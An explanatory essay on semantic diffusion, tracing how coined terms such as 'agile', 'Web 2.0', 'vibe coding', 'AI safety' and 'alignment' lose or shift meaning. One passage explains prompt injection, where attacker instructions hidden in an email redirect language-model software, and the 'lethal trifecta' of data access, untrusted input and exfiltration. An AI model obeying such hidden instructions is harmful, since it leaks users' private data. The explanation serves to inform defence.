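# Semantic diffusion: how coined terms such as "agile" and "AI safety" lose meaning

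## What did Martin Fowler mean by "semantic diffusion"?

Semantic diffusion is the weakening of a coined term's definition as people other than its originators spread the term. Software developers mostly use the phrase to complain that a piece of jargon no longer means what its inventor said it meant. Critics now make a similar complaint about "AI safety" and "alignment". Whether the complaint holds in a given case depends on what "semantic diffusion" covers.

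Martin Fowler is a British software developer and author who joined the consultancy Thoughtworks in 2000 and helped write the 2001 Manifesto for Agile Software Development. Part of his website is a "bliki", which he described in 2003 as a cross between a wiki and a blog (quoted in Belshaw, *Substrate is a bliki?*).

Martin Fowler described semantic diffusion in a 2006 bliki entry, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes its two central passages in *Semantic Diffusion* (2025). In the first, Fowler says that semantic diffusion happens when a person or group coins a word, often with a "pretty good" definition, and the word then spreads through a wider community in a way that weakens that definition. If the definition weakens enough, it disappears, "and with it any usefulness to the term".

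Each part of Fowler's definition excludes something. Most words have no known coiner or founding definition, so a change in their meaning is not semantic diffusion in his sense. A slogan that was vague from the start has little meaning to lose. Spread alone does no harm, since a term can in principle reach many people with its meaning intact. Uselessness is a risk only late in the process, so a term can weaken somewhat and still be useful.

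The second passage attributes the loss of meaning to people outside the founding group, who start to use the term "without being careful about following the original definition". This describes careless retelling, but not a committee that widens a term on purpose or a vendor who puts a respected label on an unchanged product. All three are easy to confuse because they can leave a word in the same state, but a remedy for carelessness will not necessarily work on the other two.

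### The telephone game, step by step

Fowler called semantic diffusion a succession of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line and then compare the last version with the first. A good example from his own field is "refactoring", a programming term he defined. *The State of Agile Software in 2018* (Fowler, 2018) describes it as a series of small changes that alter a program's internal structure without changing its observable behaviour.

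Suppose a programmer reads this and tells a colleague, accurately enough, that refactoring means tidying code in small steps without breaking it. The colleague then says in a meeting that the team will spend the week refactoring, and a manager takes the word to mean tidying up. The manager has heard the word used only once and has never seen the definition, so doesn't know that the steps must be small and must not break the code. By the time the manager passes the word on, it covers any large rewrite. This example is invented, but Fowler does complain of people announcing that they are refactoring and that their software will therefore be broken for two weeks.

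Definitions mostly lose conditions as they spread, because a listener can easily drop a condition but can hardly restore one without going back to the source. The loss is also hard to notice. In the telephone game, the garbled sentence sounds wrong, and the players hear the original at the end. A coined term stays the same while its definition changes, so people who all say "refactoring" have no reason to compare definitions until a project goes wrong.

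Small losses of meaning add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a definition has three conditions, and each retelling preserves each condition with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all three survive is 0.9³, or about 0.73, after one retelling, 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, after two, and 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, after five. So even if every speaker is 90% reliable on each condition, four people in five could end up with an incomplete definition.

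The same arithmetic suggests two remedies. If the fifth speaker looks up the original before talking, the next listener again has a 0.73 chance of getting the full definition, however badly the first four speakers did. Shorter definitions also help, since one with a single condition would survive five retellings with probability 0.59. The model is simplified, though. It assumes that nobody repairs a definition by accident or by hearing it twice, and that every condition is equally likely to be lost.

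### Experiments with chains of people

Psychologists have studied this kind of chain in the laboratory, though with messages rather than coined terms. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which people passed on information about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, with no script and no time limit. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. The analysis covered up to ten people in each chain. The researchers transcribed the conversations, identified 61 separate units of information, and tracked which units each speaker passed on.

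Most units disappeared along the chains. In the chain that the paper presents as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. Later speakers added seven new units, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions, and after that a given unit had roughly a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's opening message were absent from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%.

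The slant of the message lasted better. Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, and speakers who thought it more dangerous tended to make the message more negative, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Something similar might happen with jargon, where people still feel that a term is good to be associated with long after they have forgotten what it requires.

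The experiment is only an analogy, though. Moussaïd and colleagues followed a loose body of facts about a chemical. Leaving out some of those facts is ordinary summarising, but leaving a condition out of a definition changes what the word applies to. Their participants could not look anything up, whereas a coined term usually has a written definition that anyone can consult. Each participant also heard one account from one person, while a working programmer hears a term hundreds of times from many people, which could correct an error or entrench it. The experiment makes Fowler's mechanism plausible, but it doesn't give a rate for it or show that it changed any particular word.

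Two later studies address more directly whether going back to the source helps. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had online workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64. In one condition, each worker shortened the previous worker's summary. In the other, workers always shortened the original, to the same target lengths. Comparing the two separates the distortion caused by retelling from the distortion caused by shortening. Retelling distorted the main point most. At a given length, the chained summaries represented a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct ones. One chain began with a study that linked coffee drinking to a lower risk of death after adjusting for smoking, and ended by contradicting that finding.

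This casts doubt on the assumption that all conditions are equally fragile, and it makes the outlook for definitions somewhat worse, since the most important part may be lost first. Workers who knew more about the topic preserved more facts when they worked from the original, but the difference was not significant among those working from someone else's summary.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries descended from the best text of the previous round kept most kinds of fact at least as well as summaries of the original did, though they kept the conclusion less well. A good plain restatement may therefore serve readers nearly as well as a difficult source, if its writer takes particular care over the central claim.

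*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether going back to the source corrects a message that has been passed along. In 14 chains with 154 participants, people wrote messages to one another about nuclear energy or food additives. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. The sixth person on one branch saw only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person on the other also read the original articles. Reading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%. It did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements, which in the nuclear energy chains stayed well above its starting level. With seven chains per topic, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that returning to the original text corrects details more readily than the attitude people have picked up along with them.

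### Restating the definition or coining a new word

Fowler thought some terms were more prone to semantic diffusion than others. By Willison's account, popular terms suffer most, because they pass through a longer chain of people and so are more likely to be misunderstood. *Personal bits of knowledge*, a set of notes that paraphrases Fowler's entry, gives a different reason, which is that the more desirable a term sounds, the more likely people are to misappropriate it. Popular terms are usually desirable too, but desirability gives people a motive to claim a word whether or not they have earned it, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the misuse. Fowler's examples in 2006, "agile" and "Web 2.0", were both popular and desirable. An attendee at a talk he gave in 2009 wrote, in *The "decline" of Agile is our own fault* (2009), that Fowler implied semantic diffusion was a downside of a movement's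 growth and success.

Fowler argues that when a term's meaning has weakened, its supporters should keep restating the original definition rather than coin a new term. Of the people who wanted to call themselves "post-agile", he said that a new word "doesn't help the fundamental problem". He thought the values and principles were what mattered, so the community might as well keep the label and explain what it stands for. His account of the mechanism also implies that any replacement popular enough to be useful would go through the same telephone game.

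Dave Thomas, who also co-wrote the agile manifesto, came to the opposite view. *Agile is Dead (Long Live Agility)* (2014) gives up "agile" as lost and proposes keeping "agility" instead. Thomas argued that anyone can buy a label after a short course, but experience has to be earned. "Agility" may be no harder to sell than "agile" was, but Thomas does identify a weakness in Fowler's remedy. Restating a definition helps people who got it wrong by accident, but does little about people who profit from the looser meaning.

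Fowler was still hopeful. According to *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a developer's post with the same title as his entry, he pointed to "object-oriented" (a way of building programs from units that combine data with the operations on it) and "patterns" (written-up solutions to recurring design problems). Both terms had been diluted in the same way, and recovered because people kept explaining what they meant. Van Gurp's response to the entry, *semantic diffusion* (2006), adds "software architecture". Researchers coined the term in 1992, every software firm soon claimed to have one, and by the late 1990s each conference on the subject opened with an argument about what it meant. By 2006, van Gurp reported, a few good references could end that argument quickly.

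These three cases show that a term can recover, but not that recovery is common, because they come from people who remember the terms that recovered, and none includes a measurement. Van Gurp writes of good words having their definitions "sharpened", so a term that recovers may end up with a different definition from the one its coiner wrote.

### The objection from ordinary language change

Many people who study language would not see semantic diffusion as a problem to fix. The linguist Dave Sayers explains in Language on the Move's *is it ok for linguists to hate new words* that linguists aim to describe usage without judging it, though he also asks whether they always manage this or always must. Ralph Keyes, who has written a history of coined words, observes in The American Scholar's *Recoined and Recalcitrant* that linguists expect new words to grow and veer in unexpected directions,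 while the people who coined them are more often bothered than pleased when this happens.

Governor (2017), in *On software development, language games, tech adoption*, makes the case to programmers. He borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use, and concludes that nobody owns the meaning of a technical term and that the coiner's intention does not matter. His example is "thread", which in computing meant a sequence of instructions that a scheduler can manage independently. Then people began to speak of threaded conversations online. Now a Twitter user can write "Thread!" in approval and be understood, and no sensible person would object that the word already had a meaning in computing.

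Governor is right about ownership, but that does little to weaken Fowler's argument. In his 2006 definition, Fowler complains that the term stops being useful, which depends on how listeners understand it and not on the coiner's rights. "Thread" is still useful because it has two settled senses that people can distinguish from context, and an engineer can still use the older one and be understood. If everyone knew that "refactoring" had come to mean a large rewrite, the coiner would have lost a word, but other programmers would have lost very little.

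Semantic diffusion does harm during the long period when people use a term in different senses and the context doesn't make clear which one they mean. If a team announces a week of refactoring, colleagues relying on the original definition can infer that the software will keep working and plan a release for that Thursday. If half the industry uses the word for rewrites, they have to ask what the team means. Returning to the original definition is practical because it is already written down, so people who disagree about the word can settle on it faster than they could negotiate a new one.

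## What happened to "agile", "Web 2.0" and "vibe coding"?

Fowler's two examples, "agile" and "Web 2.0", and the much newer "vibe coding" started differently. "Agile" came with a short list of values, "Web 2.0" with a list of websites, and "vibe coding" with a description of how one programmer worked on his weekend projects.

### Agile

In 2001, seventeen specialists in software development methods met at Snowbird, Utah, and wrote the Manifesto for Agile Software Development. According to *Limitations of Agile Software Processes* (Rumpe, 2014), they agreed on what "agility" meant to avoid confusion about it. Their principles include delivering working software frequently, welcoming changes to requirements and talking face to face.

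Fowler recalled in his 2018 talk that the manifesto's authors mostly didn't care about the order of its four values, but did want "Individuals and Interactions over Processes and Tools" to come first. He takes this to mean that a team should choose its own way of working and keep changing it. This definition is demanding but imprecise, since it doesn't name any practice that a team must follow.

Fowler first heard people complain that agile was losing its way in about 2005. In those years a client could still invite him to talk about anything except agile. By 2018, clients were telling his colleagues that they already did agile, but the colleagues would find something very different from what they expected. Fowler calls this "faux-agile", work that has the name but not the practices and values. He also attacks the "Agile Industrial Complex" for imposing methods on teams, and admits that he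 is part of it as a speaker and consultant.

One supposedly agile organisation he visited had about six programmers writing software for four senior retail planners. The programmers and planners had never spoken, because the organisation did not allow it. A "product owner", a role from the agile method Scrum, carried messages between them, and four people had held that job within a year. At Snowbird, the programmer Kent Beck had suggested calling the new approach "conversational", a word that would have been harder than "agile" to apply to an organisation that banned its programmers and planners from talking.

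We can't tell from Fowler's story whether anyone there knew better. A manager who had learned Scrum as a set of job titles could have set up the arrangement in good faith, or a consultant selling Scrum could have done so without caring. Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren Tengberg (2018), in *Misaligned Values in Software Engineering Organizations*, found signs of both carelessness and salesmanship. In late 2017 they interviewed 14 employees, from engineers to senior managers, at four organisations in Sweden that all claimed to be agile. Nearly all the interviewees saw agile as the only serious option, but they explained its core meaning in quite different ways. The confusion at one organisation was so bad that management banned the word internally, and staff said "team-based organization" instead.

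Some managers also told Lenberg and colleagues that, when hiring developers, who had come to expect agile, they regularly exaggerated how agile they were. New employees found out soon after they started. These managers knew that the label didn't fit, so a clearer definition would not have stopped them. Fourteen interviews can't show how common either problem is, but they show that both can affect the same word at the same time.

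*What Makes Agile Software Development Agile?* (Kuhrmann, Tell and colleagues, 2021) had a much larger sample, 556 of the 1,467 responses to a 2017 online survey. Participants rated how agile or traditional their project was in eleven areas, such as testing and risk management, and reported which of 24 methods and 36 practices they used. Only 83 participants, or about 15%, gave consistent ratings across all the areas, and 46 of those rated their project as consistently agile. The researchers then tested whether the use of each method or practice was related to the ratings in each area, 660 combinations in all. Projects that used Scrum had different ratings in every area from those that didn't, but no method or practice guaranteed or prevented agility.

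That isn't good evidence that the word has lost its meaning, because the people who wrote the manifesto would probably have predicted it. They ranked people above processes, so they had no reason to think that any process would make a team agile. Kuhrmann and colleagues also measured how agile people thought their projects were, not whether the projects followed the manifesto, and a single survey can't show a change since 2001. *Modelling Interrelations Between Agile Practices* (2025) notes that some researchers use "agile practice" for a single activity and others for something closer to a whole method. So there is decent evidence that people mean different things by "agile", but the claim that its meaning has weakened over time rests mostly on the testimony of insiders such as Fowler.

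The programmer Graham Lee suggests another cause in sicpers.info's *The Vizzini Effect*. He points out that most people who work in software were not working in it five years earlier, so they learned its classic ideas secondhand. The work has also changed. Releasing software every two weeks was a light routine in about 2000, but it may feel bureaucratic to a team that now releases several times a day. A team could therefore keep an agile practice exactly as the originators taught it and find that it no longer seems agile.

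### Web 2.0

Tim O'Reilly's publishing company and an events firm, MediaLive International, came up with "Web 2.0" while brainstorming about a conference, which they first held in October 2004. *What is Web 2.0?* explains that they began with examples, labelling Britannica Online and personal websites Web 1.0 and their counterparts, Wikipedia and blogs, Web 2.0. They looked for the underlying principles afterwards. About a year and a half later, Google listed 9.5 million mentions of the term, and O'Reilly was complaining that companies used it as a marketing buzzword without understanding it. But he also wrote that Web 2.0 had a "gravitational core" and no hard boundary, which made it difficult to prove any of those companies wrong.

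In August 2005 the software developer Tim Bray argued with O'Reilly over whether the term "Web 2.0" was worth having. Sam Ruby, another developer, agreed partly with each in *Agile Web 2.0 Development*, a post on the blog intertwingly. He thought the term was relevant then but would fade by 2009, as "P2P" (peer-to-peer) had faded since 2001. In his own account of the web's three generations, Ajax, a technique for updating part of a page without reloading it, was only a refinement of Web 1.0. O'Reilly's diagram listed it as a feature of Web 2.0. Ruby and O'Reilly both knew the subject well, so careless retelling is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

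O'Reilly then tried to write the definition down in *Web 2.0*, subtitled "Compact Definition?". The definition is nearly 90 words long, and Dempsey (2005) was already quoting it in *Web 2.0 again* on 2 October 2005. It includes software that its makers update continually, services that improve as more people use them, data that others can reuse, and richer pages. A definition with so many conditions would probably lose some of them as people repeated it. Even *Web 2.0 Architectures*, a book from O'Reilly's own press, describes it as broad enough to support many interpretations.

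By the end of 2006 O'Reilly was using a shorter definition of Web 2.0, about systems that exploit network effects to get better as people use them. Davis (2006), in *Redefining Web 2.0*, reports that a reader asked whether this meant more users or more use by each user, and that O'Reilly answered "both". In December 2008 O'Reilly wrote that he seemed "to have lost the battle to define Web 2.0" (quoted by Willison in *4 posts tagged "jargon"*). The definition he meant had only two parts: using the network as a platform, and building systems that improve the more people use them.

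So O'Reilly had dropped several conditions himself. Bokardo's *Web as Platform* complains that the term ended up meaning "nothing more than the Web itself", and criticises him for courting business people while alienating technologists. "Web 2.0" is a weak example of semantic diffusion, because its coiner named a conference first, defined the name later and then kept revising the definition. Companies that borrowed the label made things worse, at least by O'Reilly's account, but they had no stable definition to distort.

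### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described it as programming in which you "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". He wrote that he asks a language model for what he wants, accepts every change without reading it, and pastes in error messages without comment until they go away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison (2025) reprints the whole post in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*.

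Willison published his article on 19 March, just over six weeks later, because people were already using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI help. The one essential condition in his definition is that the programmer doesn't review the code. He argues that a programmer who has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else is doing ordinary software development, even if a language model wrote every line. Four days later, in *Semantic Diffusion*, he complained that people "couldn't be trusted to read all the way to the end" of Karpathy's post.

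That explanation is not quite right, because "forget that the code even exists" is in the opening sentence. Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) quotes that sentence in full, but defines vibe coding as a way for people who can't code to make apps by writing prompts. Communications of the ACM, a leading computing society's magazine, also quotes it, but uses the term for the whole shift from manual coding to AI code generation. Both uses are broader than the original definition, so looking up the source may not help much if the reader doesn't notice which part of it is the condition.

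Karpathy was relaxed about the definition of "vibe coding". He replied to Willison that it would "take some time to settle on definitions", and that he used the term when he felt like the dog in a popular animation that inspects a car engine with no idea what it is doing. He added that he rarely vibe coded fully and more often still looked at the code. His description of a mood gives other people less guidance on how to use the term than Willison's strict test does.

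Willison's *6 posts tagged "semantic-diffusion"* include a complaint about two publishers and three authors who got the meaning wrong in their books on vibe coding. In another post he asks whether the broader sense would cover an editor that completes a single line, or a programmer who copies code from a website without knowing that an AI wrote it. He found no clear boundary, which is a good practical reason to prefer the narrow sense.

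Dictionaries quickly took up the term "vibe coding". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, records that Merriam-Webster listed it as slang in March 2025 and that Collins made it word of the year that November. Two studies show more clearly what people mean by it.

*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on 46 Reddit threads and 88 LinkedIn posts from May 2025 or earlier, and on interviews with 11 people who had tried vibe coding. One LinkedIn user defined it as using language models to generate code from natural language, which drops Karpathy's condition. An interviewee with 46 years of programming experience stayed close to the original, saying that you don't care what the code looks like as long as it behaves as you expect. People's wording varied, but most definitions shared key features, and the researchers describe vibe coding as involving little or no reading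 or writing of code. They did not count how many people used each sense, but the original condition had survived among many of the people who practised vibe coding.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 239 articles, papers and posts relevant to defining the practice. Of these, 69% described generating code from natural language, 33% described semi-autonomous AI agents and 24% described AI assistance in general, and a source could fall into more than one category. Some of the sources never use the term "vibe coding", because the search also covered related phrases, so the percentages don't measure how people use the term.

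Siddeeq and colleagues found that their sources disagreed about how much review vibe coding involves, so they left review out of their minimum definition and treated Karpathy's version as a "stricter form". This was reasonable, but *Vibe Coding* uses Willison's sense, so a careful reader who looks the term up in the research literature can now find either one.

### Meanings guessed from the name

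Willison's explanation differs from Fowler's telephone game. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025), he argues that people who hear a new term don't look for its definition. They guess, and if the words suggest an obvious meaning, they assume it is right.

He learned this from "prompt injection", the name he gave in September 2022 to an attack on software built on language models. *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes a report in The Economist that others coined the term independently. The software combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, such as an incoming email, where an attacker can hide new instructions. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same cause. People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad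 prompt into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking. Willison wrote a post explaining the difference, but he says nobody read it.

A company that confuses the two may watch its own users for bad prompts and ignore the emails its software reads.

Someone who guesses a term's meaning from its words can get it wrong on first hearing, without a long chain of retellings. Retelling can drop any part of a definition, but people who guess from the same words will often make the same guess, so the wrong meaning can quickly come to look like the accepted one. "Web 2.0" sounds like a newer version of the web, which is roughly what critics said it came to mean. "Agile" is an ordinary compliment, and almost any company could think it applies.

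Willison is generalising from experience here. A researcher could test the idea fairly easily by asking people to guess what an unfamiliar term means and checking whether their guesses predict how its use later changes.

### Defending a word, replacing it or making it opaque

Fowler defends the original meaning, but the record so far is discouraging. O'Reilly gave up after about three years, and Fowler was still defending "agile" in 2018, thirteen years after he first heard the complaint. His examples of words that recovered are also open to dispute, because Lee lists both "object-oriented" and "design patterns" among the terms whose meaning has changed. Lee says people now often call any programming in a language with a "class" keyword object-oriented, and use "design patterns" only for the examples in one well-known book.

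Defenders of the narrow sense of "vibe coding" have had a little more success. That sense survives in research and technical writing, and Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, still uses it despite what he calls "rapid Semantic Diffusion". He uses "agentic programming" when a language model writes the code and a programmer reviews it. He thinks the distinction matters because code that nobody has read is more likely to be insecure and hard to maintain, so it suits disposable software for a small audience.

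Fowler opposed replacing "agile" with "post-agile", but here he keeps the term "vibe coding" and gives a separate name to the practice that people had confused with it. Willison (2026) does the same in *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, where "agentic engineering" means building software with AI agents that can write and run code. A separate name might work better than correction alone, because people can then discuss reviewed AI code without calling it "vibe coding". But Fowler and Willison have already chosen slightly different names. In May 2026 Willison reported, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, that the two practices had started to converge in his own work. If programmers stop reviewing code, the distinction could disappear even if people use the words carefully.

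Replacing a term entirely has had some success. According to *The Vizzini Effect*, "open source" replaced "free software" to avoid confusion over what "free" meant in business, and "DevOps" retold the ideas of agile to people who had missed or misunderstood them. Both names caught on. But Lee lists "open source" among the terms whose meaning has changed, because he thinks it now mostly means free components for building subscription products. So a replacement can lose its meaning too, although it may still be useful for some years.

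Willison's latest idea is to choose a term whose meaning nobody can guess. He uses "lethal trifecta" for an AI system's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The phrase doesn't reveal what the three things are, so he hopes people who hear it will search for the answer. The Economist took up the phrase in September 2025. Fowler (2026) uses it correctly in *Fragments*, where he passes on advice to split up an AI system's work so that no agent has all three.

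Willison coined both "prompt injection" and "lethal trifecta" for a similar audience, and no company would want to claim either term. That makes it more plausible that people misunderstood "prompt injection" because they guessed its meaning from its name. But two terms are a very small sample, and two correct uses of "lethal trifecta" by careful writers don't show what most people understand by it. The word "lethal" can still mislead, since the danger Willison describes is stolen data. The term is also new, although people were misusing "vibe coding" within a few weeks.

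## Have "AI safety" and "alignment" lost an original meaning?

Unlike "vibe coding", "AI safety" has no single coiner or founding post against which to check later uses. It joins two ordinary words, and researchers from different fields have used it for different problems. People who say its meaning has changed therefore disagree about what it originally meant.

### Two histories of "AI safety"

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, belongs to a community that worries AI could cause human extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he writes that this community adopted the term "AI safety" in about 2015. He thinks its members wanted to make their concern more respectable by putting it in a wider category, along with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

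This was deliberate broadening rather than careless retelling, and it caused problems for the people who wanted it. When Krueger joined the institute, its other research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularised "existential safety" to fight the same dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier. The community also used to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety. This distinction grouped research on fairness and car crashes together, though the two fields were almost entirely separate. It also implied that extinction was a distant risk, which Krueger never believed.

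Krueger is recalling events from inside the community, and he offers the motive as his own view. His account also leaves the original meaning unclear. If the community chose "AI safety" because it was broad, the term was broad from the start, and its members lost only a private name for their own concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say instead that a meaning centred on catastrophe is as old as the phrase. Their evidence for this is one quotation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field. But they also quote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world systems, a much broader subject. Both meanings were probably in use early on.

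Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the acceptable level varies between industries. International standards for electronic systems and for cars rely on this definition. Fearnley and Habli therefore count existential risk, the meaning that Krueger's community wanted to recover, as a later addition.

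Fearnley and Habli chose this definition as their baseline because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industry already uses the definition, and engineers broadly agree on it. These are good reasons for the choice, but they don't show that the first people to say "AI safety" had this definition in mind. In a footnote, Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Some of the difference they find may therefore be between two fields, rather than a change in what either field means by "safety".

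Whether existential risk is a new kind of harm is also debatable. Extinction would harm human health on the largest possible scale, so the engineering definition already covers it. Fearnley and Habli point out that discussions of existential risk also include the loss of human autonomy and of people's capacity to create value and meaning. These losses go beyond the engineering definition. But when the worry is that AI will kill people, the new elements are the cause and the lack of any accident record from which to estimate the likelihood.

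### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli take the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm, such as bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The word later came to cover new kinds of case (horizontal creep), including bullying among adults at work and harassment online. It also came to cover milder cases (vertical creep), including acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

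Fearnley and Habli find that, besides existential risk, the main horizontal addition to AI safety is systemic injustice, such as when a hiring system disadvantages applicants because of their race. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets under "societal harms", alongside misuse and loss of control. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. The institute's list of harms included poor conditions for workers who help produce AI systems.

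The vertical addition is emotional wellbeing. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm. They also study milder effects such as fatigue and distraction, which might cause a pilot to make a mistake. Some AI researchers now want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effect on its users' mood and mental health, whether or not that effect leads to an accident.

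Fearnley and Habli think that changes in the technology drove much of this widening. Lonely people could not turn to an old nuclear plant's control system for companionship, so its engineers had no reason to consider emotional dependence. If that is right, part of the widening is a sensible response to new dangers, unlike the distortion in a telephone game. They also mention that political actors sometimes broaden a concept on purpose to make an issue seem more serious. They don't estimate how much each cause contributed, and their evidence is definitions and examples, not a count of how usage changed over time.

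They see two benefits in the wider meaning. It encourages people to consider more of the ways an AI system can do harm, and how those harms interact. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safe" could now refer to so many harms, developers have to state which ones they have considered and for whom they have reduced the risk. This second benefit is a little odd, though, since developers have to list the harms partly because "safe" no longer specifies them.

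Broadening the term "AI safety" has caused quarrels within the field. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries. Other researchers dislike the addition of existential risk because they don't want their work associated with movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which stress the long-term future. A vague boundary also makes it harder to weigh safety against other goals and to tell whether a result is progress on safety.

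Fearnley and Habli do not call the change progress or decline. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, while using only the engineering definition could miss serious harms. They want researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using. This is sensible, but it is also roughly what people have to do when a term is no longer clear on its own.

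### The case for a broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They use "conceptual engineering", in which philosophers ask what a concept ought to mean, given what people need it for. They want a definition of AI safety that explains why the field's central projects belong together and helps reduce harm.

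On the first point, they compare their definition with one limited to future catastrophes and one limited to engineering methods. The catastrophe definition would exclude much of what the field already does, because work on resisting attacks or understanding a model's internal workings applies to present systems as much as future ones. Catastrophic and lesser harms also have overlapping causes. They argue that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text used to train them. The engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which has been central to the field.

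Their broad definition still leaves some research out. Research into whether a government may legitimately use AI to make certain decisions is not necessarily about harm, and neither is research into new forms of political representation. Tasioulas's complaint about including every value would therefore not fully apply to their definition.

The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community with the broad definition ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent and consults whichever experts know most about preventing it. The other two rule out some useful projects in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention by saying that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first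 if it deserved to.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume from the start that the broad community has good judgement. A real funder with a broad definition could still favour projects that are popular or easy to assess. They say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, which would give it an advantage over work on extinction even if work on extinction mattered more. Whether the broad definition reduces harm therefore depends on how well funders can correct for this.

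In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also object to tying the field to extinction. Fearnley and Habli report that the paper traces AI safety to systems engineering, and they quote its objection that the focus on existential risk emerged despite "decades of engineering and technical progress in building robust and reliable AI systems". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see a broad meaning as restoring the field's history, whereas Krueger thinks it diluted a narrower concern.

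Fowler's account assumes that a term had an original definition, and "AI safety" may never have had one. An engineer and someone worried about extinction can each first understand the phrase in terms of their own field, and reasonably think that the other has changed its meaning. They can't settle the matter by going back to the source, because each would go to a different one. The ambiguity is still a practical problem. If a company announces that it has doubled its AI safety team, a listener can't tell whether the new staff will study extinction, car crashes or offensive jokes.

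### How "alignment" came to describe chatbots

"Alignment" has a better claim to an original meaning. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) explains that people concerned with existential safety introduced the term for the specific technical problem of making an AI system share a person's goals or values closely enough that the person could safely delegate to it and trust it not to act against them. At the time, most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly to speak of a machine's goals.

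Krueger says that GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, changed this. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't reliably follow instructions. It could translate, for example, but users had to find a clever way to make it do so. If a user typed a list of fruit names in English and French and left the last French name blank, GPT-3 would probably fill in the right word. Alignment techniques turned this kind of model into a product that responded to plain requests.

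Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that the original problem was getting them to *want* to do it. A model can fail at a task because it doesn't know how, whatever its goals are. The newer use also drops the condition that the system must be trustworthy enough to be given control. This looks more like Fowler's semantic diffusion than anything in the history of "AI safety", since a small group used the term in a fairly specific sense and a much larger group adopted a looser one.

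There are still reasons for caution. Krueger is only one source, and he says that even before the term became mainstream, people often used "alignment" for the existential safety community itself, or for any technical work on keeping AI from destroying humanity. The larger group also needed a name for a real problem, and the techniques that solved it came out of the original research. Krueger's 2021 PhD thesis said that "alignment" was more specific to existential safety than "AI safety" was. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the two terms might have been swapped in that remark five years earlier.

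### Intent, values and assurance

"Alignment" now refers to three different questions, which a single example can illustrate. Suppose a furniture importer uses an AI system to translate letters from foreign suppliers. The system has intent alignment if it tries to translate each letter faithfully, as the importer wants. If it mistranslates a rare dialect word it has never encountered, the error shows a lack of ability rather than a lack of intent alignment.

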